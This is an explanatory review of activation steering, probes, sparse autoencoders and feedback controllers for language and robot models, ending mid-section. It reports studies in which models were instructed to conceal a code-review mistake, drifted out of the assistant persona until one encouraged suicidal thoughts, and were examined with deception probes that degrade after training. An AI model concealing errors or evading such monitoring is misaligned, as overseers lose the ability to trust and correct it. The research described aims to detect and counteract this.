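# Human-supervised changes to AI internal activations: stability, feedback and control

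## Reading and changing a model's internal state

A language model is a neural network that continues text. To do this, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations. These differ from its weights, which are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can measure its activations while it works, which is called a reading, or deliberately change them before the computation continues, which is called an intervention. An intervention alters what the model writes.

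When readings of a model's internal state determine the interventions, and each intervention changes later readings, the two form a feedback loop like the one between a thermostat and a heater. The loop can settle, overshoot, drift or damage what it controls. A language model is more complicated to control than a heater because it can sometimes report the change, counteract it or make the change itself. People control the loop to the extent that they can set it, limit it, stop it and reverse its effects.

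### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which information flows only forward along the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the word "bar" near the start of two sentences, one about closing time and the other about metal. The activations at "bar" are the same in both sentences because the words that distinguish the pub from the rod come later.

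Each token passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the description of this path that most later work uses. Every token has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. A layer reads from the list, computes something and adds the result back in:

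stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention part copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. The MLP (a small network inside the layer) works on one token at a time. Layers only add to the stream, so anything written there stays for all later layers unless one of them writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, though most of their analysis concerned toy models of one or two layers.

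Attention uses a key and a value from each earlier token. The key determines how much weight later tokens give that token, and the value is the content they copy. Neither changes once the model has processed the token, so the software stores both in the key-value cache, or KV cache. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes how the prompt fills the cache in one pass and each new token then appends its own entries. The cache matters here because it holds the results of past computation, including computation that someone altered.

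### Steering vectors

The usual intervention starts with two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as polite and rude requests. A researcher runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer, averages them within each set and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space called a steering vector.

Variants differ mainly in where the subtraction happens and how many prompts it uses. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises the common ones. Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts. Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences over many pairs, which should reduce the effect of any one pair's peculiarities. Inference-Time Intervention works inside individual attention heads and targets truthfulness. Another method uses the first principal component of the differences, which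 is the main axis along which they vary.

Suppose the residual stream held two numbers instead of thousands. Two polite prompts give activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), which average (5, 6). Two rude prompts give (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). Subtracting the rude average from the polite one gives (3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8). If a new prompt gives activation h = (2, 1), its reading along v is the dot product v·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

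Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, give the two standard operations. Adding the vector replaces h by

h + αv

where α is the steering strength. With α = 5 the activation becomes (5, 5) and the reading rises from 2 to 7. Removing the direction replaces h by

h − v(v·h)

which here gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), with a reading of zero. Addition pushes every activation by the same amount whatever its reading was. Removal takes out as much of the direction as it finds and leaves the rest of h alone. The removal formula works only if v has length one: with the raw difference (3, 4) it would subtract 25 times too much.

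Vector length also complicates addition. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales each vector to length one before multiplying by the strength, while *Steering Awareness* (2025) keeps the raw length by design. In the example, α = 5 under one convention produces the same change as α = 1 under the other. Values of α from different papers therefore cannot be compared without knowing the vectors' lengths.

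### How long an intervention lasts

Reading or changing a model's activations leaves its weights unchanged. Retraining changes the weights, and Nguyen and colleagues note that it needs new data and a great deal of computation and can harm fluency or unrelated skills. A change to the weights also affects every later conversation until someone restores the old ones. An activation change can still affect a conversation after the researcher stops applying it, because the KV cache stores keys and values computed from the changed activations.

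*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes by which a vector added at one layer affects later computation. The change carries upward through all the layers above, and it carries forward into later tokens, which attend to the altered keys and values. If the software adds the vector again at every token, the effects can compound into what the paper calls "oversteering". The two routes follow from the model's architecture, but the paper's claim that one-time editing is more stable deserves some caution, because it supports the paper's own method, which edits the cache only once.

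In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) isolate the forward route. They took a 64-layer model from Alibaba's Qwen family and added a vector for a concept such as love or bread to layers 21 to 42, but only while the software was caching a scripted first exchange. Then they removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. When the prompt included a document explaining how cached states might carry such information, the probability of "yes" was about 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Because the text was the same in both conditions and the vector had been removed, only the cache could have carried the information. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Without the document, however, the probability rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%, so a trace in the cache may have no visible effect until later text leads the model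 to use it.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute ran a similar comparison on two other Qwen models. They asked each model to pick the earlier vector from ten options, once with the steered cache intact and once with the steering cleared from it. The intact cache raised the probability of the right option by 14.3 percentage points in the larger model and 8.2 in the smaller. These results are consistent with the earlier comparison, though most of the work was done in a two- or three-day hackathon and the team warns that it is rough. Stopping an intervention completely requires clearing or recomputing the cache, but any text the model wrote under steering still remains in the conversation.

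### Probes and sparse autoencoder features

The dot product v·h is already a simple reading. A probe is a more deliberate one: a small classifier that someone trains on labelled examples to estimate from activations whether a concept or behaviour is present. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest version. For a text of n tokens with activations h₁ to hₙ, a linear probe computes

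score = (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ) / n

where training has chosen w to separate the labels. A standard function then converts the score, plus a constant, into a number between 0 and 1, and the system acts if that number exceeds a threshold.

Probes add little computation because they use activations the model has to compute anyway. In the Gemini study, the best probes matched a separate language model acting as a classifier in spotting prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Google has deployed probes of this kind. They are less reliable on input unlike their training data. For instance, averaging over tokens dilutes a brief signal in a long prompt. If ten tokens in a prompt of ten thousand look suspicious, they contribute a thousandth of the score. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long prompts by using the highest-scoring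 tokens instead of the mean. They also report that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

Sparse autoencoders can find features in a model's activations without someone deciding in advance what to look for, as a probe requires. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained them on activations from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. An encoder turns each activation into a much longer list of numbers, and a decoder uses that list to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many non-zero entries at once. Each entry corresponds to a feature with its own direction in activation space. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. The reconstructions accounted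 for at least 65% of the variance in the original activations, so the features missed up to 35% of it.

Jørgensen and Hansen treat features as linear probes that come without labels, and they show how to write with them as well. To clamp a feature, they set its entry to a chosen value, decode, and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. Everything else cancels, and the net effect on the stream is

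(chosen value − current value) × the feature's decoder direction

The encoder does the reading and the decoder supplies the direction for writing, and the two need not coincide.

The labels given to autoencoder features may be unreliable. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In their more realistic setting, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. On real activations, autoencoders with parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a feature as a unit. An automatic loop might still work if the feature's reading tracks the behaviour, but a person who supervises the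 loop by looking at the feature's name also needs that name to be accurate.

### Open and closed loops

A heater on a timer that runs from six to eight whatever the weather is an open loop, because its action is fixed in advance and doesn't respond to the result. A thermostat closes the loop by adjusting the heat in response to the measured temperature. If the setpoint, or target temperature, is 20 degrees and the reading is 17, the error is 3 degrees. The gain determines how strongly the controller responds to the error, so with a gain of half a kilowatt per degree, the heater delivers 1.5 kilowatts. An open window is a disturbance, an influence on the reading that the controller did not cause.

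This thermostat never quite reaches its target. If the room loses heat at a steady 1 kilowatt, the heater matches the loss only when the room is 2 degrees below its target, so the room settles at 18 degrees. Nguyen and colleagues point out that steering has the same lasting error. They also describe the usual tradeoff, in which a higher gain shrinks the error but makes oscillation more likely, and note that whether the loop is stable depends on how the model's layers respond.

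If the setpoint for politeness in the two-number example is 4, the current reading of 2 gives an error of 2. A controller with a gain of one adds 2v, which moves h to (3.2, 2.6) and raises the reading to 4. A later layer or a rude message from the user may then push the reading away from 4, and a closed loop would respond to that change.

Adding a vector with a fixed coefficient α is open-loop control, because the size of the change doesn't depend on the current activation. Removing a direction or clamping it to a set value is closer to feedback control, because the size of the change does depend on the current activation. A single application still includes no check of its result. When removal or clamping is repeated at the next layer or token, each correction responds to the effects of earlier ones, which makes the control closed-loop.

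Researchers often use the term "feedback" more loosely than this. Nguyen and colleagues describe both addition and removal as feedback controllers, but their error signal is the difference between average activations on two sets of training prompts, which researchers compute before anyone uses the model. When the software later adds the resulting vector unchanged, the intervention is open loop at run time, even if they used feedback to compute the vector.

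### Three speeds and three writers

These feedback loops run at three speeds. The fastest runs between layers, where a reading at one layer determines a change at the next before the model produces another token. A slower loop runs between tokens or conversation turns, and its changes affect later computation through the KV cache and the text. The slowest runs between training updates, where readings from many outputs determine how the weights change.

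Readings go wrong in different ways at different loop speeds, and in the slowest loop they go wrong because what is being measured changes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a measurement by Taufeeque and colleagues of how well deception probes rank deceptive examples above honest ones, where a score of 0.5 is chance. After reinforcement learning that never used the probe as a target, the average score outside the probes' original domain was 0.376 across four models, with wide variation. A loop that kept relying on such a probe would, on average, push the model in the wrong direction.

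The writer, meaning whoever or whatever decides the change, can be a person, an automatic controller or the model itself, as when UK AISI gave models steering vectors to apply as tools. A person can pick α before a conversation or adjust it between turns, but is too slow to intervene between two layers of a computation that takes a fraction of a second. At that speed, people can control changes only through setpoints, limits and stopping rules that they fix beforehand.

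Each case can be described by what the loop reads, what it changes, who decides, and what stops it. In their experiment, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read the probability of "yes" and changed the residual stream in the middle layers. They decided everything in advance, which makes it an open loop. They stopped it by removing the vector, but the vector's effects remained in the cache.

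## Corrections made while a model is generating

Each token a model writes becomes part of the text it processes next, so a correction made during generation can change the readings that determine later corrections. If steering leads the model to write a politer word, its politeness reading may stay high without more steering, because the model is now continuing a politer sentence. Mistakes carry forward too, since a correction that is too strong may produce an odd word that the model then has to continue from.

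How well a feedback loop can detect the effects of its earlier steering depends on where the software reads the activations. Suppose it reads the residual stream after layer 16 and adds the steering vector at the same point. The vector changes the later layers, including the keys and values they store in the KV cache. It does not change layers 1 to 16, and at the next token each of those layers attends only to its own cached entries. Steering can therefore affect later readings only by changing which tokens the software picks.

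### CLABS: choosing which tokens to steer

In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) built a controller with this arrangement, called Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS). It always adds the same vector at the same strength and varies only which tokens receive it. A budget fixes the share of tokens it may steer, such as 20% or 50%. They reason that many tokens already agree with the target behaviour, so steering them achieves little while still pushing the activations away from the range the model encountered in training.

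At each token, the controller takes the dot product of the activation with the steering direction and standardises it:

ŝ = (reading − usual mean) / usual standard deviation

A value of 0 is typical, and 1 is one standard deviation closer to the target behaviour than usual. The setpoint in the experiments was 0.75, so the error is e = 0.75 − ŝ. The controller also keeps a running average of the error, ē, which mixes 80% of its previous value with 20% of the current error and so covers roughly the last five tokens. It then computes a steering probability:

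p = p₀ + 1.0 × e + 0.2 × ē

The controller clips p to the range from 0 to 1 and steers the token with that probability. Engineers call this a proportional–integral controller because it responds to both the current error and accumulated past error. The starting value p₀ determines how much of the budget the controller uses overall. For example, with a p₀ of 0.1, three tokens might go as follows.

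| Token | Reading ŝ | Error e | Running average ē | p before clipping | p used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.16 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.00 | −0.25 | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0 |

At the second token the controller has reached its limit, so a larger error would get the same response. Engineers call this saturation. These gains make it likely, because p goes from 0 to 1 while the reading moves by only about one standard deviation. If the readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation near 1, at most about 38% of them fall within that range. CLABS would then act as a switch for most tokens, with p at either 0 or 1.

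That matters for the paper's stability proof, which assumes that p stays strictly between 0 and 1. The proof uses a simple model of the text loop. Each reading keeps a fraction φ of the previous one, rises by g if the software steered the previous token, and otherwise drifts toward an unsteered level with some noise. The errors settle if two conditions hold. First, g times the first gain (1.0 here) must be no larger than φ, so that a correction never flips the sign of the error. Second, the gain on the running average must stay below a limit that is very loose at these settings. Some loops that don't meet these conditions are stable too. The model treats g as a steady push, whereas real steering at a single layer moves the next reading only when it changes a word. Eshraghi and colleagues claim this guarantee only for the simplified model.

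Like the thermostat, this controller settles short of its target. With φ = 0.5, g = 0.4, an unsteered level of 0 and p₀ = 0.1, it settles 0.37 standard deviations below the setpoint if it responds only to the current error, and 0.34 below if it also uses the running average. An integral term that summed all past errors without discounting older ones would remove the gap, provided the controller did not saturate first.

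### What CLABS achieved

Eshraghi and colleagues tested CLABS on two small models without chat training, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They tried to make text less toxic, more fearful or sadder, and scored the results with separate classifiers. They compared CLABS with steering random tokens, tokens where the model was uncertain about the next word, and tokens whose readings fell below a fixed threshold. They calibrated every method to steer the same share of tokens, with the same vector and strength, so the methods differed only in which tokens they picked.

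At the smallest budgets, CLABS and the threshold rule shifted the text two to three times as much as the random and uncertainty-based rules. At a moderate budget, with about half the tokens steered, CLABS achieved 89–92% of the emotional shift from steering every token.

The evidence that memory helps is weaker than the evidence that using the current reading helps. In one test on Gemma, again with half the tokens steered, a constant probability cut the toxicity score by 0.12. Using only the running average cut it by 0.15, using only the current error by 0.21, and using both by 0.24. Scores varied by 0.02 or 0.03 between runs, so the gain from adding the running average to the current error is barely larger than the noise.

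Choosing tokens well also protected fluency, which the team measured by perplexity. Perplexity is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. On ordinary instructions, with anti-toxicity steering on 80% of tokens, perplexity was 26.5 for CLABS and 39.9 for random choice, against 23.0 without steering. Two AI judges slightly preferred the CLABS answers to the unsteered ones. But when the team steered Gemma toward fear on 80% of tokens, the judges preferred the CLABS answers in only 41% and 43% of comparisons, because adding fear to an answer makes it less helpful however well the controller times the steering.

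Running CLABS takes about a millionth as much computation per token as the model itself. Preparation takes more, because the direction comes from a sparse autoencoder that must already be trained for that layer, and p₀ needs recalibrating for every budget. Eshraghi and colleagues calibrated p₀ with steering switched on, because the steered text changes the readings that later decisions depend on.

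### Readings from a robot's surroundings

In a robot model, feedback can pass through the physical world instead. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the mug in the microwave" and outputs a movement. The robot moves, the camera takes another image, and the model runs again without keeping any activations from the previous movement. A correction can therefore have a lasting effect only by changing the position of the arm and the objects around it.

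Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to make simulated robot arms move higher or faster by controlling ten units inside OpenVLA's MLPs. They chose units whose outputs promote words such as "up" and "forward". A single image contains no information about speed, so their proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller takes its measurement from the environment. It compares the arm's height or speed with a setpoint of twice the starting height or 30 centimetres per second. It then sets all ten units to the same value, between 0 and 20, based on the current error, the sum of past errors and the error's rate of change.

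The team also trained a small neural network to replace the PID controller, rewarding it for both the steering measure and task completion. The network takes as input the ten units' activations, their latest changes, its own previous settings and the time elapsed. It needs separate training for each task. In one comparison, success fell from 75% to 65% when the team trained it without starting from the PID controller's outputs.

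The main tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of household tasks. Averaging over the four groups gives these results:

| Steering | Task success, steering height | Task success, steering speed | Average speed, steering speed (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 71.4% | 14.2 |
| Fixed at 5 | 70.8% | 71.6% | 14.4 |
| Fixed at 10 | 71.3% | 57.9% | 14.1 |
| Fixed at 20 | 27.4% | 1.9% | 12.3 |
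| PID controller | 71.0% | 72.5% | 14.3 |
| Trained controller | 73.9% | 76.1% | 14.2 |

Babu and colleagues conclude that closed-loop steering avoids the damage that fixed steering does, and it clearly beats the strongest fixed setting. In one example, fixed steering lifted a mug so high that the arm hit the top of the microwave, while the trained controller reduced its steering as the mug went in. But the controllers hardly changed the speed, which stayed at less than half the setpoint. Average speed includes pauses for grasping, so the team also measured how far speed rose above 20 centimetres per second. That measure and average height barely changed either. A controller that does very little will also leave task success intact, and a fixed setting of 5 did about as well as the PID controller.

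The published gains support this reading. If speed were measured in centimetres per second, an error of 16 multiplied by the proportional gain of 4 would give 64, which the limit would cut to 20. A fixed setting of 20 failed almost every time. Since the PID controller did not fail, it presumably used other units and applied much smaller corrections.

Results were more encouraging on a second set of simulated tasks, based on the BridgeData V2 collection. The PID controller raised the team's measure of time spent high up from 39 to 47, and task success rose from 40% to 46%. The strongest fixed setting raised the measure about as much, but task success fell to 12.5%. Average speed rose from 16.9 to 18.9 with the PID controller and to 21.4 with the trained one.

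An unreachable setpoint can also cause integral windup, in which the sum of past errors keeps growing while the output is at its limit and the error remains. If the arm then overshoots, the controller doesn't ease back until errors in the opposite direction have reduced that sum. Windup is a real risk in the robot study, because its formula adds up past errors without discounting older ones and both setpoints were above anything the unsteered robot reached. The risk is much lower in CLABS, which uses a running average that can never exceed the largest error included in it.

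### Using a feature's history

*SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses how a reading changes over time, whereas CLABS responds to its size. The method also steers robot models, but it takes its readings from activations. For each task, the researchers record 24 attempts and label each one a success or a failure. They then search a sparse autoencoder's features for the one whose pattern over time best separates successes from failures.

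The software describes a pattern by taking three readings at a time and recording only their order. The readings 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 count as "lowest, highest, middle", and so do 2, 5 and 3. Three readings can fall into six orders, and the software counts how often each one occurs, both for adjacent readings and for every second reading. Together with a few summary statistics, these counts give 18 numbers that describe a run of any length. A slow success and a fast one can therefore have similar descriptions without anyone aligning their timing. However, the description ignores how strong the feature is.

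During a new attempt, the controller steers only if the history is long enough, and similar enough to the recorded attempts, to support a comparison, and if it looks more like the failures than the successes. To choose the strength, the controller calculates the effects of a range of positive and negative values and applies the one that should bring the pattern closest to the successes.

Zhou and colleagues tested steering on two robot models, π0.5 and Fast-WAM, using nine two-armed tasks and nine tasks for robotic hands, with 200 attempts per task. Steering raised π0.5's average success from 69.0% to 77.7% on the two-armed tasks and from 62.3% to 71.9% on the hand tasks. It raised Fast-WAM's from 69.3% to 78.6% and from 23.3% to 26.8%. Success improved in 34 of the 36 combinations of task and model. The two exceptions were both with Fast-WAM: its success at clicking a mouse fell from 7%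 to 5%, and it never solved a two-handed Tower of Hanoi puzzle with or without steering.

Steering raised the average success rate of real robots at folding cloth, moving a ping-pong ball and pushing a cube from 31.1% to 52.2%. With 90 attempts per method, that gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the lead over the best competing method, which averaged 40.0%, could be. Steering added about 16 milliseconds to the 208 that π0.5 takes for each decision. Steering the part of the model that produces movements, instead of the part that processes images and instructions, gave an average success rate of only 33.3% on the real robots.

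The two checks account for much of the benefit. On a separate benchmark of eight tasks, the full method raised success from 23.6% to 36.1%. Success was 29.9% without the failure check and 23.1% without the history check, which is no better than without steering. Simply waiting 10 or 20 steps before steering gave 24.6% and 24.9%, so the history check does more than postpone the first correction. The exact strength mattered less, as fixing it while keeping the checks lowered success by about two percentage points in the two-armed tasks.

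### What delay does to a loop

SteerAct's checks have to agree several times in a row before steering starts or stops. This prevents rapid switching, but it also means that the controller reacts later. The effect of lateness is easiest to see in the simplest possible loop, in which each step removes a multiple K of the current error:

e(t+1) = e(t) − K e(t) = (1 − K) e(t)

Each correction multiplies the error by 1 − K, where K is the gain. The error shrinks when 1 − K is between −1 and 1, so any gain between 0 and 2 is stable. A gain of 1 removes the error in one step, and gains between 1 and 2 overshoot by less each time.

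Now suppose that the reading is one step old:

e(t+1) = e(t) − K e(t−1)

The error may already have changed by the time the controller corrects it. Both loops in the table use a gain of 1.5 and start at an error of 1, which had been constant until then.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh reading | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.13 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| One step old | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | −1.25 | 1.75 | 3.63 |

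At step 2 the second controller still acts on the original error of 1 and pushes down again, although the error is already negative. Substituting e(t) = λᵗ gives λ² − λ + K = 0. For K above one quarter, both solutions have size √K, so the error shrinks only if K is below 1. At K = 1 the error cycles forever through 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1. With a reading two steps old, the limit on K falls to about 0.62. A gain tuned with fresh readings can therefore become unstable just because the readings arrive later.

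Real controllers have such delays. Two of the rules that Eshraghi and colleagues compared with CLABS use the model's uncertainty about the next token. This can be computed only after the last layer, which is too late for an intervention at layer 16, so those rules use the uncertainty from the previous step. They did worst at small budgets, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the delay from that of the weak link between uncertainty and toxicity. A running average also adds delay. With CLABS's settings, the errors in it are four tokens old on average, which is one reason to give it a small gain.

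### Steering only past a threshold

Many controllers do no running calculation and act only when a reading crosses a threshold. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared two such methods with fixed steering in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave models malicious instructions, such as to conceal a mistake in an earlier code review, and measured how far steering restored honesty. In a second set of tests, they did the same for compassion toward people in distress.

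They trained a classifier to separate activations from honest and dishonest answers. It supplies both a steering direction and a boundary, m. Writing r for a token's reading along the direction, the three methods do the following:

- Fixed steering adds the same amount to every reading.
- Target projection moves r to a set value s if r is below m, and otherwise does nothing.
- Mirrored steering adds 2α(m − r) if r is below m, and otherwise does nothing.

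Suppose the boundary m is 3 and the target s is 5. Target projection moves readings of 2 and 2.9 both to 5. Mirrored steering with α = 1 reflects them across the boundary, to 4 and 3.1, so a reading just below the boundary changes only slightly. Neither method changes a reading of 3.5.

The strengths that worked best moved tokens much further than a mirror reflection would. For honesty, the team used α = 4, which puts a token seven times as far above the boundary as it had been below it. This is a gain of 8 relative to the token's distance from the boundary, and in a loop that corrected in both directions, the error would grow sevenfold at every step. The threshold prevents this because the method doesn't push a token back once it has crossed the boundary.

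The table shows an AI judge's scores, out of 100, for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With the malicious instructions and no steering, the model scored 24 for honesty and 25 for compassion. With good instructions, it scored 93 and 81.

| Method | Honesty, all tokens steered | Honesty, answer only | Compassion, all tokens steered | Compassion, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 75 | 38 | 78 | 62 |
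| Target projection | 77 | 42 | 75 | 62 |
| Mirrored | 62 | 42 | 71 | 62 |

All three methods lost much of their effect on honesty when the software steered only the answer, not the prompt. The cache then holds the malicious instructions as the model processed them without steering. Every new token attends to them, so the correction has to counteract their influence throughout the answer.

Fixed steering is competitive in the table, but it did the most damage on other measures. It lowered scores on all three general benchmarks. In five-turn conversations about concealed failures and ten-turn conversations with a distressed user, it also caused the most repetition, both within answers and between turns, while mirrored steering caused the least. Repetition is a natural hazard of this kind of loop because each answer becomes part of the model's input for the next one.

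A threshold protects ordinary text only if that text falls on the side where no correction is applied. On Llama, neutral benchmark prompts gave honesty readings close to or below the threshold. Target projection therefore moved many harmless tokens to its set value, which reduced the model's general ability. Mirrored steering used the same threshold but did less harm, because it changes tokens near the threshold only slightly.

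The honesty direction also worked on problems unlike its training examples. On MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they believe when pressured to lie, Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with target projection. In Among Us, a game where hidden impostors must deceive the rest of the crew, the team steered only the impostors, and the crew's share of wins rose from 49% to 95%.

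### Persona drift and activation capping

A model's behaviour can change during a conversation even when nobody is attacking it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B depart from the helpful assistant character that their training gives them. They called this departure persona drift.

To build the scale, they had each model play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions as each one under several different prompts. For each character the model played convincingly, they averaged its activations. They then subtracted the average over those characters from the average for the model's normal answers. The resulting direction is the Assistant Axis, and a high reading along it means the model is close to its usual character. Persona vectors, which researchers have also used to shape a model's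 character during training, are built in a similar way.

Other AI models then played users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over each answer and measured the average's position along the axis. The models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing. The measurements fell much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, for all three models and all three simulated users.

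The measurements suggest that drift comes mostly from the user's latest message rather than from a slow build-up. From the content of that message alone, the team could predict 53–77% of the variation in where the next answer would fall on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous answer. In control terms, the user is a strong disturbance at each turn, and the model's earlier position adds comparatively little. Earlier turns still matter indirectly, because they influence what the user says next.

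A low reading makes a harmful answer more likely but does not guarantee one. In one experiment, models took on a character in one turn and received a harmful question in the next. Their second answer was harmful more often when the first was further from the assistant persona, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Characters at the same distance could still behave very differently. For example, a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel, though both were about equally far from the assistant persona.

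Activation capping limits how far the reading can fall. If v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the limit, each correction replaces the activation h by

h − v × min(v·h − τ, 0)

Despite its name, the cap sets a floor on the reading. In the earlier two-number example, where the reading is 2, a limit of 4 makes the minimum −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the reading to 4. If the reading had been 7, the minimum would have been 0 and the formula would have changed nothing. The cap doesn't use earlier readings, which seems reasonable for a disturbance that comes mostly from the latest message.

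Lu and colleagues chose the limit from readings on 912,000 answers, some in the usual character and some in other roles. They compared limits at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. They report that the average normal answer also lies near the 25th percentile, which is surprising because the usual character is at the far end of the scale. If so, roughly half of normal answers fall below the limit, and the cap makes many small adjustments to ordinary text as well as stopping large departures from the usual character.

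Capping helped only when applied at several layers at once. The best settings were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. Repeating the cap across layers creates feedback within the processing of each token as well as across the conversation.

The team tested capping with prompts that ask a model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. The best settings cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The team chose those settings partly by their scores on these same tests, so results on new material may be somewhat worse. In a simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama without the cap drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts, and capping reduced this behaviour.

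Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave a rate of roughly 26–35%. The same kinds of question asked without a character produced harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. The cap keeps one reading above a limit and does not change any other direction in the activations. It cannot distinguish the angel character from the demon character, and it has nothing to correct when a model gives a harmful answer in its normal assistant voice.

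Capping also affects some behaviour that people want. Requests to write in a particular author's voice lowered the readings too, and a cap would pull a fictional villain written for a novelist back toward the assistant, just as it would a dangerous character. None of the four ability tests measures fiction or role-play, so they would not show this effect. Capping also complicates monitoring. A reading taken just after the correction is never below the limit, however far the model would otherwise have gone, so a useful record has to include the reading from before the correction.

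## Features that can be read but not reliably steered

CLABS and activation capping both read a model's activations along one direction and push them along the same direction. This works only if the direction that reveals a behaviour also helps to produce it. A direction is predictive if reading the activations along it shows what the model is likely to do, and causal if changing them along it changes what the model does. Many directions are both, but a direction can predict behaviour well without being causal.

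### Two correlated features

Suppose a customer-service model has one feature, a, that equals 1 when the customer is angry, and another, b, that equals 1 when the model is about to apologise. Only b affects whether it apologises. In 100 conversations, the two usually agree:

| | Apology (b = 1) | No apology (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Angry customer (a = 1) | 45 | 5 |
| Calm customer (a = 0) | 5 | 45 |

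A probe that reads only *a* makes the correct prediction in 90 of the 100 conversations. But setting *a* to 1 when the customer is calm doesn't produce an apology, because *b* is still 0.

The usual method of subtracting averages picks up both features. In the conversations with an apology, a averages 0.9 and b averages 1. In those without one, the averages are 0.1 and 0. The steering vector is therefore (0.8, 1). Adding it makes the model apologise, but also makes it treat a calm customer as angry, which might lead it to offer a refund. This side effect comes from the correlation in the examples, so averaging over more conversations of the same kind would not remove it.

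A feedback loop can hide the mistake of steering a feature that doesn't affect the behavior. A controller that reads and writes feature a will reach its setpoint exactly while the number of apologies stays the same. If it instead reads a and writes b, the feature that does affect apologies, it will produce them, but its reading of a won't change, so it will keep strengthening the intervention until it reaches its limit. To find out which feature affects the behavior, someone has to change one while holding the other constant.

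Even for a single concept, the best direction for detecting it can differ from the direction that represents it. Jørgensen and Hansen take this point from work on brain imaging by Haufe and colleagues. Suppose one activation contains a concept plus noise, and a second contains only the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the concept perfectly, so the ideal probe is (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first activation, so its direction is (1, 0). Steering along the probe would also change the second activation, which is unrelated to the concept. For this reason, Jørgensen and Hansen use a sparse autoencoder's decoder directions, rather than its encoder directions, to represent concepts.

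### Anthropic's study of social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure how well a feature's label predicts its effects. Templeton and colleagues had already shown that turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. The new study tested whether steering the same model would have the expected effect on benchmark scores, and what else it would change.

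From millions of features, the researchers picked 29 related to social bias and political views, and added a constant along each one at nine strengths between −20 and 20. They tested the model's knowledge with MMLU, which covers general subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers medical research. They tested for bias with BBQ, a set of questions covering nine kinds of bias, such as age and disability. They also asked the model multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

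Steering at strengths between −5 and 5, in the study's own units, had relatively little effect on the knowledge scores. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable. The same range held for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers.

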